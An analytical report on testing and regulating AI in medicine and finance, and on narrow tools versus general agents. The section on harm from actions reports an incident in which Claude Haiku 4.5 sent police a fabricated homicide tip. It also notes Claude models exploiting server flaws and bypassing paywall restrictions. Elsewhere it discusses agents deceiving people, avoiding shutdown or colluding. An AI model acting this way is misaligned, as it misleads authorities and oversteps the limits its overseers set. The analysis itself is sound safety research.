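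More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even when they came from different companies. The researchers' regression predicts that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would share about 74% of their wrong answers on the first set of questions. These models are now old, but if the pattern continues, more accurate models will make fewer errors and share a larger proportion of them.

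It is hard to say how much of this agreement is excessive. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, points out that two models can agree often because both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones. Kim and colleagues largely avoid this problem by looking only at questions both models got wrong. But some wrong options are more plausible than others, so even models with nothing in common would probably agree more than a third of the time.

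*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, but these figures need similar caution. The paper defines error as the stated probability minus the outcome, so two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have a correlation of 1, because the outcomes are the same for both. Some of the answers may also have been in the models' training data. The correlations are consistent with the three models failing together, but we can't tell from them how much of the overlap comes from shared training.

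There is less medical evidence, but it supports the same conclusion. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, from September 2026, found that models from different families were nearly always right but gave identical wrong answers on the hardest questions. A doctor who checked one of those answers with a second model would have had the mistake confirmed. Disagreement between models is still a useful warning, as it was for photographs of buildings, but agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right.

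Shared errors also distort tests in which one language model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that a grader overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks wrong answers as correct when it would have given the same ones. A hospital that used one language model to estimate another's error rate would therefore tend to underestimate it, unless the grader was the less accurate model.

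Kim and colleagues also simulated the effect on job applicants. Each firm used a language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. When 20 firms each picked a model at random, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants independently at random, the figure would have been 0.3%. Some of those rejections were probably deserved, since every firm had the same job description and some applicants were a poor match for it.

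Specialist models can cause the same problem. Hundreds of hospitals installed Epic's first sepsis model, so if it missed a type of patient in Michigan, it was likely to miss them elsewhere too. A bank that trains gradient-boosted trees on its own loans is less likely to share its competitors' errors, because its model learns from different borrowers. But a shared specialist model's errors are limited to one task. If the same hospitals used one general model for triage, drug advice and discharge planning, one faulty update could cause errors in all three at once.

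## Approving a medical device for one stated use

Medical regulators authorise a product for a stated use, so a company can't sell a model for drug advice just because it did well in triage. The company has to state what the product is for, work out how it could harm patients and test it on suitable cases. One example is a CT triage tool that the Israeli company Aidoc built on a foundation model, so it doesn't fit neatly into either the specialist or the general category.

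### A triage tool for CT scans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the tool, BriefCase-Triage: CARE Multi-triage CT Body, on January 7, 2026. In documents published by the FDA (2026), Aidoc says the software checks adults' CT scans of the chest, abdomen or pelvis for 11 urgent findings, including appendicitis, bowel obstruction and liver injuries. When the software detects one, it sends a specialist an alert with a low-quality preview image. Radiologists still read every scan in full, and the software never moves a scan down their reading list.

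Aidoc fine-tuned a foundation model on labelled scans and then locked it, so its weights don't change in use. Like Lang1, the resulting specialist began as a foundation model. Aidoc had already obtained clearance for a rib-fracture tool built the same way.

The FDA cleared the CT tool because it judged the tool "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, Aidoc's own detector of aortic dissection (a tear in the body's main artery). A safety case requires more than equivalence, because it has to include a direct argument that the product is safe enough. But Aidoc's test summary contains much of the material for a safety case.

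### From a claim to its evidence

A safety case has four parts: a claim, its context, an argument and evidence. The claim is what the manufacturer wants others to accept, and the context sets out the conditions under which it should hold. The argument breaks the claim into smaller claims, until each is small enough for a piece of evidence to support it.

For Aidoc's tool, the claim might be that a hospital can use it to get urgent scans read sooner without putting other patients at unacceptable risk. The context would include adult patients, CT slices between 0.5 and 5 mm thick, and a radiologist who reads every scan.

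*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a six-stage method, developed at the University of York, for building the argument when part of a system has learned from data. Aidoc did not present its evidence in this form, but most of the evidence fits it.

1. **Scope.** The developers describe the model's role and the hazards it could contribute to. If Aidoc's tool misses a finding, the scan stays in the ordinary queue. If it raises a false flag, a radiologist may read that scan first while a sicker patient waits.
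2. **Requirements.** They turn the hazards into measurable targets. Aidoc's were an AUROC above 0.95 for each finding, and at least 80% for both sensitivity (the share of scans with the finding that the tool flags) and specificity (the share without it that the tool leaves unflagged).
3. **Data.** They specify what data would be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Aidoc's test scans came from six American sites and four makes of scanner, and three senior radiologists determined the correct answers.
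4. **Learning.** They record how they trained the model and why they chose that design. Aidoc's public summary has little on this beyond the labelled images and the locked foundation model.
5. **Verification.** They test the finished model on data kept apart from development. Aidoc used 280 scans for each finding, about half of them with the finding.
6. **Deployment.** They check that the model works within the hospital's systems and plan how to monitor it. Aidoc measured an average of 45 seconds from scan to notification.

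The argument that a missed finding does no extra harm assumes that radiologists don't take the absence of a flag as reassurance. Aidoc's study tested only the software, so it provides no evidence about how radiologists react. The 80% targets also make sense only because a radiologist reads every scan. A tool that replaced the radiologist would need much stricter targets.

The test scans differed from the training scans "in time or center", so some may have come from hospitals that also supplied training data. After the experience with Epic's sepsis alert, a buyer would want results from new hospitals alone. Aidoc also doesn't say whether the test scans were separated in the same way from the scans used to pretrain the foundation model.

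In its conclusions, Aidoc describes both tools as detecting blood clots in the lungs, which neither does. This mistake in the stated use is probably text left over from another application. It doesn't affect the test results, but every other part of a safety case depends on the stated use.

Monitoring should be fairly easy, because the radiologists' reports provide a correct answer for nearly every scan. Suppose a hospital confirms 100 cases of appendicitis in a year. At the miss rate in Aidoc's test, the software should fail to flag about two of them. Six or more misses would be a good reason to investigate, because that would happen by chance in only about 2% of years.

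### What a test result can support

Aidoc's tool met its targets for all 11 findings. The table shows four of them, including those with the highest and lowest sensitivity.

| Finding | Test scans with it | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spleen injury | 140 | 99.3% (96.1–100%) | 98.6% |
| Appendicitis | 141 | 97.9% (93.9–99.6%) | 97.8% |
| Abdominal or pelvic abscess | 139 | 95.0% (89.9–98.0%) | 95.7% |
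| Obstructive kidney stone | 150 | 94.0% (88.9–97.2%) | 96.9% |

These figures are direct evidence about misses and false flags. As with sepsis, though, a larger share of flags will be false in practice, because the findings are much rarer than in the test. If 2% of a hospital's scans showed appendicitis, 1,000 scans would produce about 20 correct flags and 22 false ones.

A hospital worried about interruptions also needs to know what share of scans with none of the 11 findings would still get at least one flag. The published results don't provide this number, because each finding was tested separately. If false flags for the findings occurred independently, the share would be about 24%. The real share is probably lower, since one confusing scan may get several false flags, and the test included patients with other diseases, whose scans may be harder to read than average.

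Other common kinds of result are less useful in a safety case for a tool like this.

| Result | What it can support |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity of the released version, at the released threshold, on scans from new hospitals | A claim about missed findings in similar hospitals |
| AUROC on the same scans | A claim about ranking, but not about misses at a particular threshold |
| Accuracy on a random split of one hospital's scans | A claim about that hospital over the same period |
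| The foundation model's score on a public medical exam | Very little, because the exam tests neither the finished tool nor its task |

MedJev illustrates the last row, because it was well calibrated on exam questions but not when predicting deaths. FDA staff have similar doubts about public benchmarks, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). They are concerned about contamination, unrepresentative questions and saturation, where most models score too close to the maximum to tell apart.

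### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a manufacturer wants to show, with 95% confidence, that its tool misses fewer than 1% of cases. If the true miss rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no misses in n positive cases would be 0.99ⁿ. The manufacturer needs enough cases to bring that chance down to 5%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ log(0.05) / log(0.99) = 298.1

It therefore needs 299 positive cases with no misses. One miss raises the requirement to 473. If one scan in 100 shows the disease, finding 299 cases requires collecting about 30,000 scans.

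Aidoc's study was too small to support a claim this strong, and the company didn't make one. At its most sensitive setting, the tool missed none of 146 cases of diverticulitis, an inflammation of the bowel. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 97.5% to 100%, so the result is compatible with a miss rate of 2%.

An overall miss rate can hide a much higher one in a small group of patients. To show a rate below 1% in each of 50 subgroups, such as ten types of patient on five types of scanner, the manufacturer would need 50 × 299 = 14,950 positive cases. Each subgroup would still have up to a 5% chance of passing when it shouldn't. To keep the chance of any wrong pass below 5%, the manufacturer would need 688 positive cases per subgroup, or 34,400 in total.

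A good tool can also fail such a test. A tool with a true miss rate of 0.1% has a 74% chance of getting through 299 cases without a miss, but almost no chance of doing so in all 50 subgroups. A manufacturer would have to allow a few misses and collect even more cases.

These totals are based on the assumption that results from one subgroup provide no information about another. If the make of scanner hardly affects accuracy, the manufacturer can combine results across scanners and test far fewer cases. The safety case must then include evidence that accuracy varies little between makes.

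The list of cases to test has no natural end when a model accepts any request. A doctor can ask about any drug for a patient with any combination of illnesses, then change the subject in the next message. According to Innolitics, FDA staff accept that nobody can test a product with open-ended inputs in every situation, just as nobody tests a doctor on every possible patient.

A manufacturer could instead draw a random sample of real requests. If experts found no serious errors in 299 answers, that would be good evidence that fewer than 1% of answers to that mix of requests contain serious errors. But a type of question that makes up 0.1% of requests has only about a one-in-four chance of appearing in the sample. The mix also changes as users find new things to ask.

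As with the sepsis alert, restricting the use makes testing possible, however the model was trained. CT scans also vary endlessly, but Aidoc can sample them from hospitals and check each flag against a correct answer. A test on 299 cases would be just as informative for a general language model that receives a fixed form and returns one probability.

However, the surrounding software has to enforce these limits. If the form has a free-text box, a user may be able to enter instructions that change the model's behaviour. UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, seems suitably strict. Innolitics describes it as a conversational interface to a fixed protocol, supervised by a clinician.

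### The FDA's rules in late 2026

The FDA regulates medical devices by intended use and doesn't authorise foundation models as such. Aidoc's clearance covers 11 findings, and a separate FDA file covers a tool for four others, including a collapsed lung. Aidoc plans to extend its foundation model to all CT and X-ray work and is developing draft reports. A draft report would be much harder to test than a set of flags because it can contain many kinds of statement.

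Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that helps doctors make decisions is exempt from the device rules. The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026), so Aidoc's tool needed clearance.

The new guidance is more lenient towards software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), this leniency doesn't extend to software that predicts the risk of a time-critical event. A sepsis alert would presumably be regulated, though Covington (2026), another law firm, points out that the FDA still hasn't defined when a decision is time-critical.

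The rules for generative AI, which produces text or other content, are much less settled. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which is not guidance and doesn't change policy. The comment period closed on October 19, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 submissions. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says formal rules may be months or years away.

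FDA staff propose to judge a product's risk by how directly it leads to action and how much harm a wrong output could do. A cardiovascular risk score ranks low on directness. A program that prescribes antibiotics on its own ranks high on directness, but lower on potential harm than a program that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Products with higher risk would need more evidence.

The proposed tests cover the finished product as hospitals will use it, not the foundation model alone. They would involve repeating runs, rewording questions, examining results for subgroups of patients, and checking whether the product is overconfident when medical evidence is uncertain. After that, a manufacturer might run the product silently alongside normal care or have clinicians assess its answers to real cases. Only some products would need a prospective study.

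The FDA also asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, strongly supports this, arguing that a study before launch tests one version on one group of patients, while monitoring can detect failures nobody predicted. This is true, but patients bear the risk until someone notices the failure. Hospitals used Epic's sepsis alert for years without checking it properly, so the trade would be reasonable only if the FDA required the monitoring and could act on the results.

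### European and banking rules

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for high-risk uses and for general-purpose models. Companies that supply high-risk systems must manage risks, control data quality, document the system and provide for human oversight. Developers of general-purpose models must document them and give information to companies that build on them, and developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce wider risks.

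The EU postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026. The law firm Cooley lists the current dates:

| Duties | Apply from |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models | August 2, 2025 |
| Stand-alone high-risk uses, including credit decisions | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

Medical AI will have to comply with both the AI Act and existing device laws, according to Taylor Wessing. To reduce duplication, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* lets the European Commission limit AI Act requirements where a product law already gives equal protection.

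In April 2026, US bank supervisors replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It recommends that a bank state a model's purpose, validate the model (normally before first use), compare its predictions with outcomes, and do further analysis before using it for something else. It also recommends that banks validate models they buy, even if the supplier keeps the code secret. The guidance isn't enforceable, but supervisors can act against unsafe practices.

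One of the tests it suggests uses data from a later period. Baesens and colleagues' comparison lacked such a test, so a bank that wanted to use TabPFN would need to add one.

The guidance excludes generative AI and agents because they are new and changing quickly. It clearly covers gradient-boosted trees and probably covers TabPFN, because TabPFN only estimates a probability. A bank that used a general language model to predict defaults would have to rely on its own risk policies. American banks therefore have the least specific guidance for the models that are hardest to test. FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models* reports that the agencies plan to request information on AI, including generative AI and agents.

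### When a supplier updates the model

Suppose a manufacturer tests a product on 299 cases in March, and the supplier of its underlying language model replaces that model in June. The March results then come from a model the product no longer uses. The new model may be better on average and still miss cases that the old one caught.

An update can also cause failures unrelated to medical knowledge. The law firm Hall Render (2026) notes that a supplier's model can affect when a product refuses to answer and how it formats its output. If a new version replies "high risk" instead of "0.31", a program that expects a number may stop working.

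The simplest remedy is to lock the version, as Aidoc did. A manufacturer that rents a model over the internet needs a contract that keeps the tested version available and requires notice of changes. Suppliers eventually retire old versions, so such a contract may only delay the problem. A manufacturer that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can keep the same version for as long as it likes.

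Another remedy is to rerun a fixed set of test cases regularly. Innolitics has proposed doing this every night to catch unannounced changes. If an update makes a product fail on 1% of cases like those in the test, a test of 299 cases has a 95% chance of revealing at least one failure. If the failure rate is 0.1%, the chance falls to 26%. The test also can't detect problems with types of patients it doesn't include.

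Repeated testing also weakens the evidence if developers use the results to choose a version. Suppose they test 20 versions, each with a true miss rate of 1% and errors independent of the others. The chance that at least one gets through the 299 cases without a miss is about 64%. The final version therefore needs a test on new cases.

The FDA can approve a predetermined change control plan for changes that a manufacturer expects to make. The manufacturer describes the changes, how it will test them, and what risks they carry. After approval, it can make the changes without a new application. This works well for planned retraining on images from a new scanner, but it's harder to write a plan for an update whose contents only the supplier knows.

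FDA staff are still considering how to handle such updates. Arnold & Porter describe options that range from a record in the manufacturer's own files to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect. The agency has also suggested that suppliers could voluntarily give it a confidential file about their models, including a commitment to announce updates. Manufacturers could then refer to this file in their own applications. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that the file wouldn't authorise the model for any use, and each manufacturer would still have to prove that its product is safe and effective.

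Cooley explains that a high-risk system already on sale in the EU when the new duties begin can stay on the market without meeting them, unless its design changes significantly. This gives manufacturers a reason to leave old models in place, even when a newer version would be more accurate.

Locking a model doesn't protect it from distribution shift, such as a new scanner or a different mix of patients, so a locked model still needs periodic retesting.

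## The proposal to build narrow tools instead of general agents

A device cleared for one stated use is easier to test than a model that accepts any request. Some AI safety researchers have proposed a similar restriction for AI as a whole. They want companies to build tools that answer questions or do one job, instead of general agents that pursue goals by acting in the world. They worry that a very capable agent with a badly specified goal might deceive people or avoid being switched off to reach that goal, and this concerns them more than wrong predictions do.

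### Tools, services and a predictor without goals

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, used Google Maps to explain the idea. The program scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. In his description, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would score highest on some measure, given the available data. A tool then displays and explains the result, while an agent carries out the action. Programmers who can separate the calculation from the action can choose to build the tool. Karnofsky thought this would remain possible for AI far more capable than people, and that such a tool would have no reason to trick its users.

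In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that people want AI to provide services, such as translating a text or designing a spacecraft. Many separate systems could provide them, each with a bounded task, and some would develop new systems. Drexler calls this comprehensive AI services. A translation program, for example, takes in a text, returns a translation and stops. Knowing a great deal of history, chemistry and psychology might help it translate better, but wouldn't give it any aim beyond the translation. Developers could also have independent systems check one another's work.

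*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes the most detailed design, Scientist AI, as an alternative to general agents. The paper argues that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals, and affordances (ways to act on the world), and that removing any one of these should prevent most cases of people losing control of an AI system. Scientist AI would have no goals, and its only action would be to state probabilities.

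One part of Scientist AI would generate possible explanations of the data, and another would average over them to calculate how likely an answer is. The averaging is meant to prevent overconfidence when the data don't show which explanation is right. Simpler explanations would start with more weight. If each extra bit of description halves the weight, an explanation ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. TabPFN averages over possible rules for a table in a similar way.

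In a 2026 follow-up, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues try to prove that such a system would be safe. Developers would never reward the predictor for what happens after it answers. They would also record most text as claims that somebody made, so that the predictor learns to explain human goals without adopting them. A separate check would withhold any answer whose estimated risk of harm is too far above the risk of staying silent.

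The proof relies on dangerous predictors being rare. A predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions to get past the check. Few possible predictors do this, and nothing in the training favours them, so it is unlikely to produce one under the paper's assumptions.

This argument does not cover misuse or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. The failures in the medical, financial and weather cases were fairly ordinary mistakes. Copies of FourCastNet, for example, had no strong tropical storms in their training data, so they predicted that Category 5 hurricanes would weaken. The proof therefore gives a hospital no reason to trust a risk score. The researchers also specify what converting text into claims must achieve, but they do not provide a finished method for doing it.

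Ordinary specialist models can break the paper's training rule. Suppose a hospital retrains its sepsis model on data from patients whose treatment changed because of the model's alerts. Some patients will have recovered because an alert led to early antibiotics, and the new version may learn that patients like them are at low risk. The model's past outputs would then have distorted what it learns, even though it has no hidden goal.

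### Three different designs

Karnofsky's tool and Scientist AI are both general, so arguments for them don't automatically support specialist models. At least three designs could replace a general agent.

| Design | Knowledge | What it can do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist predictor | One task | Return one kind of prediction | eCARTv5, the hospital warning score |
| General predictor | Broad | Answer questions, but take no other action | Scientist AI |
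| Domain-limited agent | Usually broad | Choose and carry out actions in one field | An airline's booking agent |

Bengio and colleagues discuss narrow agents only briefly. A developer could train one on limited data or distil it from a general model by training a smaller model to copy part of what the larger one does. The developer could then restrict its actions to one field, such as driving a car or running drug-discovery equipment. They think such agents might be safe to operate if their abilities are limited enough, but warn that several narrow agents could collude. They suggest using Scientist AI to check each proposed action.

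Their definition of a goal is broad enough that some specialist predictors have goals. They write that a classifier has a preference if its developers artificially give one class twice the weight of another. eCARTv5's developers did something equivalent when they discarded most of the uneventful training examples. There is no reason to fear that eCARTv5 will seize power, because it almost completely lacks the other two requirements.

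### The argument in four premises

The case for narrow tools depends on four premises:

1. Narrow tools are accurate enough for the job.
2. Their failures are easier to foresee than those of general agents.
3. They can do fewer kinds of harm.
4. The system around them stays narrow, so nobody connects a tool to software that acts on its output without a check.

If all four hold, people should prefer a narrow tool wherever one can do the job.

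The first premise holds for some tasks. Specialist models with enough labeled data predicted readmission and emergency admission better than general models, but general models were better at identifying roofs and walls. The second premise holds more for testing than for individual errors. Specialist models are easier to test, yet hospitals used Epic's first sepsis model for years without checking it properly. Nearly all of this evidence compares one predictor with another, so it is of little use for judging agents that act.

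### Harm from actions and harm from predictions

An incident Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 shows a kind of harm that a risk score can't cause. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the company had set its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18, one of those pages was about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia and included a police tip form, which the model used to submit a tip.

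Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which the model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description of the killer. The tip went to spam and never reached an investigator. Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. Anthropic's report also describes Claude models exploiting software flaws on outside servers and getting around restrictions to reach data that the owners charge for. The company has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

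Anthropic had instructed the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but hadn't forbidden it to submit forms. Anyone writing a list of forbidden actions has to anticipate every way an agent could cause trouble, and this list had a gap. eCARTv5 doesn't need such a list because it can only return a score.

Claude wouldn't need one either if the surrounding software read only a probability from it, so the incident isn't a reason to restrict a model's training data. It also doesn't show how often agents misbehave, because the coverage omits how many runs went as intended.

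A narrow tool may be capable of fewer kinds of harm and still do as much harm overall. The false tip seems to have done little damage, whereas a falsely reassuring sepsis score can delay antibiotics if staff trust it enough. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that risk rises with the control people hand over, and that misplaced trust in an unsafe system leads to further harm. By that standard, a doctor who always follows a risk score has handed over a lot of control.

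People can also misuse a tool that works perfectly. A lender could use a model of default risk to find desperate borrowers and sell them expensive loans. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use Scientist AI to design biological weapons or propaganda. Narrow training does help here, because a model that knows only about loans can't assist with a weapon. A general predictor avoids the Philadelphia kind of accident but can be misused in many more ways than a specialist.

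### Pressure to let the model act

A company that starts with a tool may not keep it a tool. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that users will replace tools with agents because agents are more useful and learn better.

The first part of the argument concerns the time human review takes. Suppose a model takes one minute to assess a loan and an officer takes nine to check the result. Making the model instantaneous cuts the total from ten minutes to nine, but removing the officer cuts it to one. The faster the model becomes, the larger the officer's share of the total time. In high-frequency trading, where competitors act in fractions of a second, a firm would hardly have time for a human check.

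Human review may also become less useful as the model improves. Gwern's example is chess played by teams of people and computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used programs to look for blunders. Later, people mainly chose among the programs' suggestions. By around 2007, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. People now contribute mostly by preparing openings.

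A system administrator described the same progression in the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. The administrator first writes a program that answers a question, then lets it act with as little human input as possible once its answers are reliable. After long experience, the administrator writes less destructive programs, but they still produce surprises.

Gwern also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to collect, which cases to study and how long to work on each. For example, a medical trial that moves patients towards the more promising treatment as results arrive can identify the best one sooner than a trial with fixed groups. An agent can also decline to act, in which case it is just a tool, so the best agent should never do worse than the best tool. This assumes the agent has learned when to hold back, which Claude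 Haiku 4.5 failed to do on the Philadelphia page.

Much of what Gwern counts as acting gives a system no power over the outside world. Gwern's examples include attention, which TabPFN uses to weigh past cases, but TabPFN only returns a probability. Other examples, such as choosing which cases to learn from, happen during development. Drexler separates development from use, so a company could build a model with active methods and then release a fixed version that performs one task. Gwern's argument that agents are more intelligent is therefore a weak reason to give a finished predictor access to email or drug orders.

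The argument from cost is harder to answer. Drexler replies that customers want services, and that a collection of bounded services could provide anything a general agent could. But he admits that there is no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, and that services could help people build dangerous agents. Karnofsky considers the possibility that teams racing for power would build agents, and answers that a team reckless enough to do this would also ignore safety theory. His remedy is security measures that stop people from launching unsafe agents. He thus gives a reason to restrict agents, but largely concedes that there is pressure to build them.

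Karnofsky also thought that people should, by default, picture very capable AI as working like a tool. *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* treats this as a testable forecast. So far it looks wrong, since by 2025 the leading AI companies were concentrating on general agents. Karnofsky (2016) recalls in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he once thought the tool–agent distinction might explain why experts weren't worried about AI. He later concluded that no field had the relevant expertise, but this leaves open whether tools are safer.

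Regulation partly counters the pressure to let a model act. Aidoc's FDA clearance, for example, covers only flagging scans for radiologists. A trading firm or a software company faces no comparable obstacle. The fourth premise therefore holds only where an institution checks how people use the tool and can stop them from extending it.

### Agents that call or build specialists

A hospital can use a general agent and a specialist model together. The agent could find the patient's record, run eCARTv5 and explain the score to a nurse, as AgentMD does with ready-made risk calculators. The system's accuracy would then depend only partly on the specialist model's.

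Suppose a specialist model catches 95% of deteriorating patients when it receives the right data. If the agent supplies data from the wrong hospital stay 10% of the time, and the specialist catches only 20% of those cases, the combined system catches 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 88%. Tests of the specialist alone would not reveal this drop, so a safety case for the combined system needs evidence about every step.

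| Step | Possible error | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a specialist | The agent picks a calculator meant for other patients | Its choices on a sample of real requests |
| Supplying the data | It takes values from an earlier admission | A comparison with records that staff have checked |
| Making the prediction | The specialist misses a case | The usual tests of the specialist |
| Reporting the result | The agent describes a 3% risk as high | A comparison of its reports with the raw scores |
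| Acting on the result | It orders treatment without approval | Tests of the software that limits its actions |

A fixed program could choose the calculator and fetch the data, which would remove two of these sources of error. The agent would then write only the explanation.

A safety case is harder to make for an agent that trains a new specialist model whenever a doctor asks for one. *ClinLens* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 126 tasks in clinical data analysis, 25 of them about predicting risk. The agents worked with records, notes, heart traces, chest X-rays and heart scans from the Boston hospital that supplied the data for MIMIC-IV. They had to write the analysis code, run it and submit an answer with its supporting files. In one type of task, they had to predict deterioration from the first 24 hours of an admission and test whether adding notes and images helped.

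The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol running in its Codex software, made an accepted submission for 86.4% of the tasks and got 54.0% of the answers right. Only 29.4% passed every check on the patients, dates, methods and files. In about a third of the tasks, the agent submitted a wrong answer with no crash to warn the user.

A correct answer was weak evidence of a sound analysis. Of the agent's 68 correct answers, 31 came with work that failed at least one check. Some of these failures may have been minor, since the checks include file formats. On one type of task, a group of weaker agent set-ups got about 92% of the answers right but produced no valid analyses.

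Those ten weaker set-ups, based on GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.7-Flash, did much better at prediction than at other work. The published results imply that they got 139 of 250 attempts at prediction tasks right, and that 83 passed every check. In the 1,010 attempts at other tasks, they got 55 right and none passed every check. Building a predictive model follows a fairly standard routine, which may explain the difference. They still failed every attempt at prediction tasks based on ICU stays, one of the four types.

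The researchers chose tasks that agents had found difficult, so these rates probably understate performance on everyday requests. The most common recorded failure outside the prediction tasks was linking evidence to the wrong patient or hospital stay. A doctor who saw only the final number would have little chance of noticing this error.

An agent could also repeat the mistake behind the sepsis alert by including doctors' orders among a model's inputs. A safety case for such an agent must cover how it builds models, since nobody has tested the next one it will build. The hospital could require the agent to state the time of prediction, have a separate program remove data recorded after that time, and test each new model on patients whose outcomes the agent cannot access. It would also need a rule that no model is used on a ward until it passes this test.

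Mitchell and colleagues propose a scale of autonomy whose highest level is a system that writes and runs new code. An agent that trains a specialist model does this, even if the product is a harmless risk score, so by this measure this use of agents is among the riskiest. Confining the code to a sealed computer with a copy of the data would remove much of the danger, because the researchers object mainly to code that runs beyond limits set in advance.

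### Agents confined to one domain

Some work still needs an agent, such as rescheduling a meeting, which means changing the calendar and writing to the people involved. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* that single-task agents are easier to secure than general ones, because developers can say precisely what a single-task agent must never do.

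The proposal's own example shows that a narrow task isn't enough to prevent harm. A calendar agent can list events, change them and send email. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting, the user agrees, and the agent emails the colleagues an explanation that reveals the medical appointment. No attacker was involved and each function worked properly, but combining them caused harm.

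To prevent this, Doshi and colleagues start with the people the agent affects and what each of them could lose. The user could lose privacy, and colleagues could miss a change to the meeting. The developers turn these losses into rules that a program can check:

- An email must not contain information that is private from its recipient.
- After every change to an event, each participant must get one email.

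Separate software checks every function call before it runs. It can block the call, allow it or ask the user, and it can require a follow-up step such as the email. The agent can't override these checks, because they don't depend on its judgement. In a formal model of the calendar agent, an automatic search found leaks of private data without the rules and none with them. The search covered only sequences of limited length. The guarantee also depends on correct labels, so if a program mislabels the appointment as public, the email goes out.

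The Philadelphia incident illustrates why a general agent is harder to restrict. Software could have blocked every form, but the model was assigned tasks on arbitrary web pages, and many ordinary tasks involve forms. A calendar agent never needs to contact the police, so its developers can leave that ability out.

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping group of researchers, reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security. Of these, 61% stated no rules for the agent's behaviour, and another 24% gave only vague goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe". The few benchmarks whose rules were precise enough to verify were all for agents in a particular domain. This fits the claim that narrow tasks make precise rules possible, but the review examined what benchmark designers wrote, not how often agents cause harm.

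The researchers then examined the rules in three of those benchmarks, including one for medical agents. Ordinary software could enforce 74% of the rules, and 95% of those needed only simple checks. In one airline benchmark, the agent's prompt includes a rule against helping with a booking if the customer has already flown part of it. An agent can overlook that rule and cancel the booking anyway, but a cancellation function that checks the flight dates would always block the cancellation.

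In the airline and customer-service benchmark, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the share of runs that broke a rule from 52% to 20%. Hong and colleagues eliminated a large class of violations by moving rules from the prompt into software, and the agents completed at least as many tasks as before. Blocking an action may help by leading the agent to try something else. The experiments covered only domain-specific agents, so they don't measure how much harder a general agent would be to secure.

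About a quarter of the rules still depended on the model's judgement, and a medical agent would need a great deal of judgement that no written rule covers. Software can reject a dose above the permitted maximum, but it can't determine whether a permitted dose is right for a particular patient. The hospital would have to check that by testing the agent's decisions on real cases or having a doctor approve each order.
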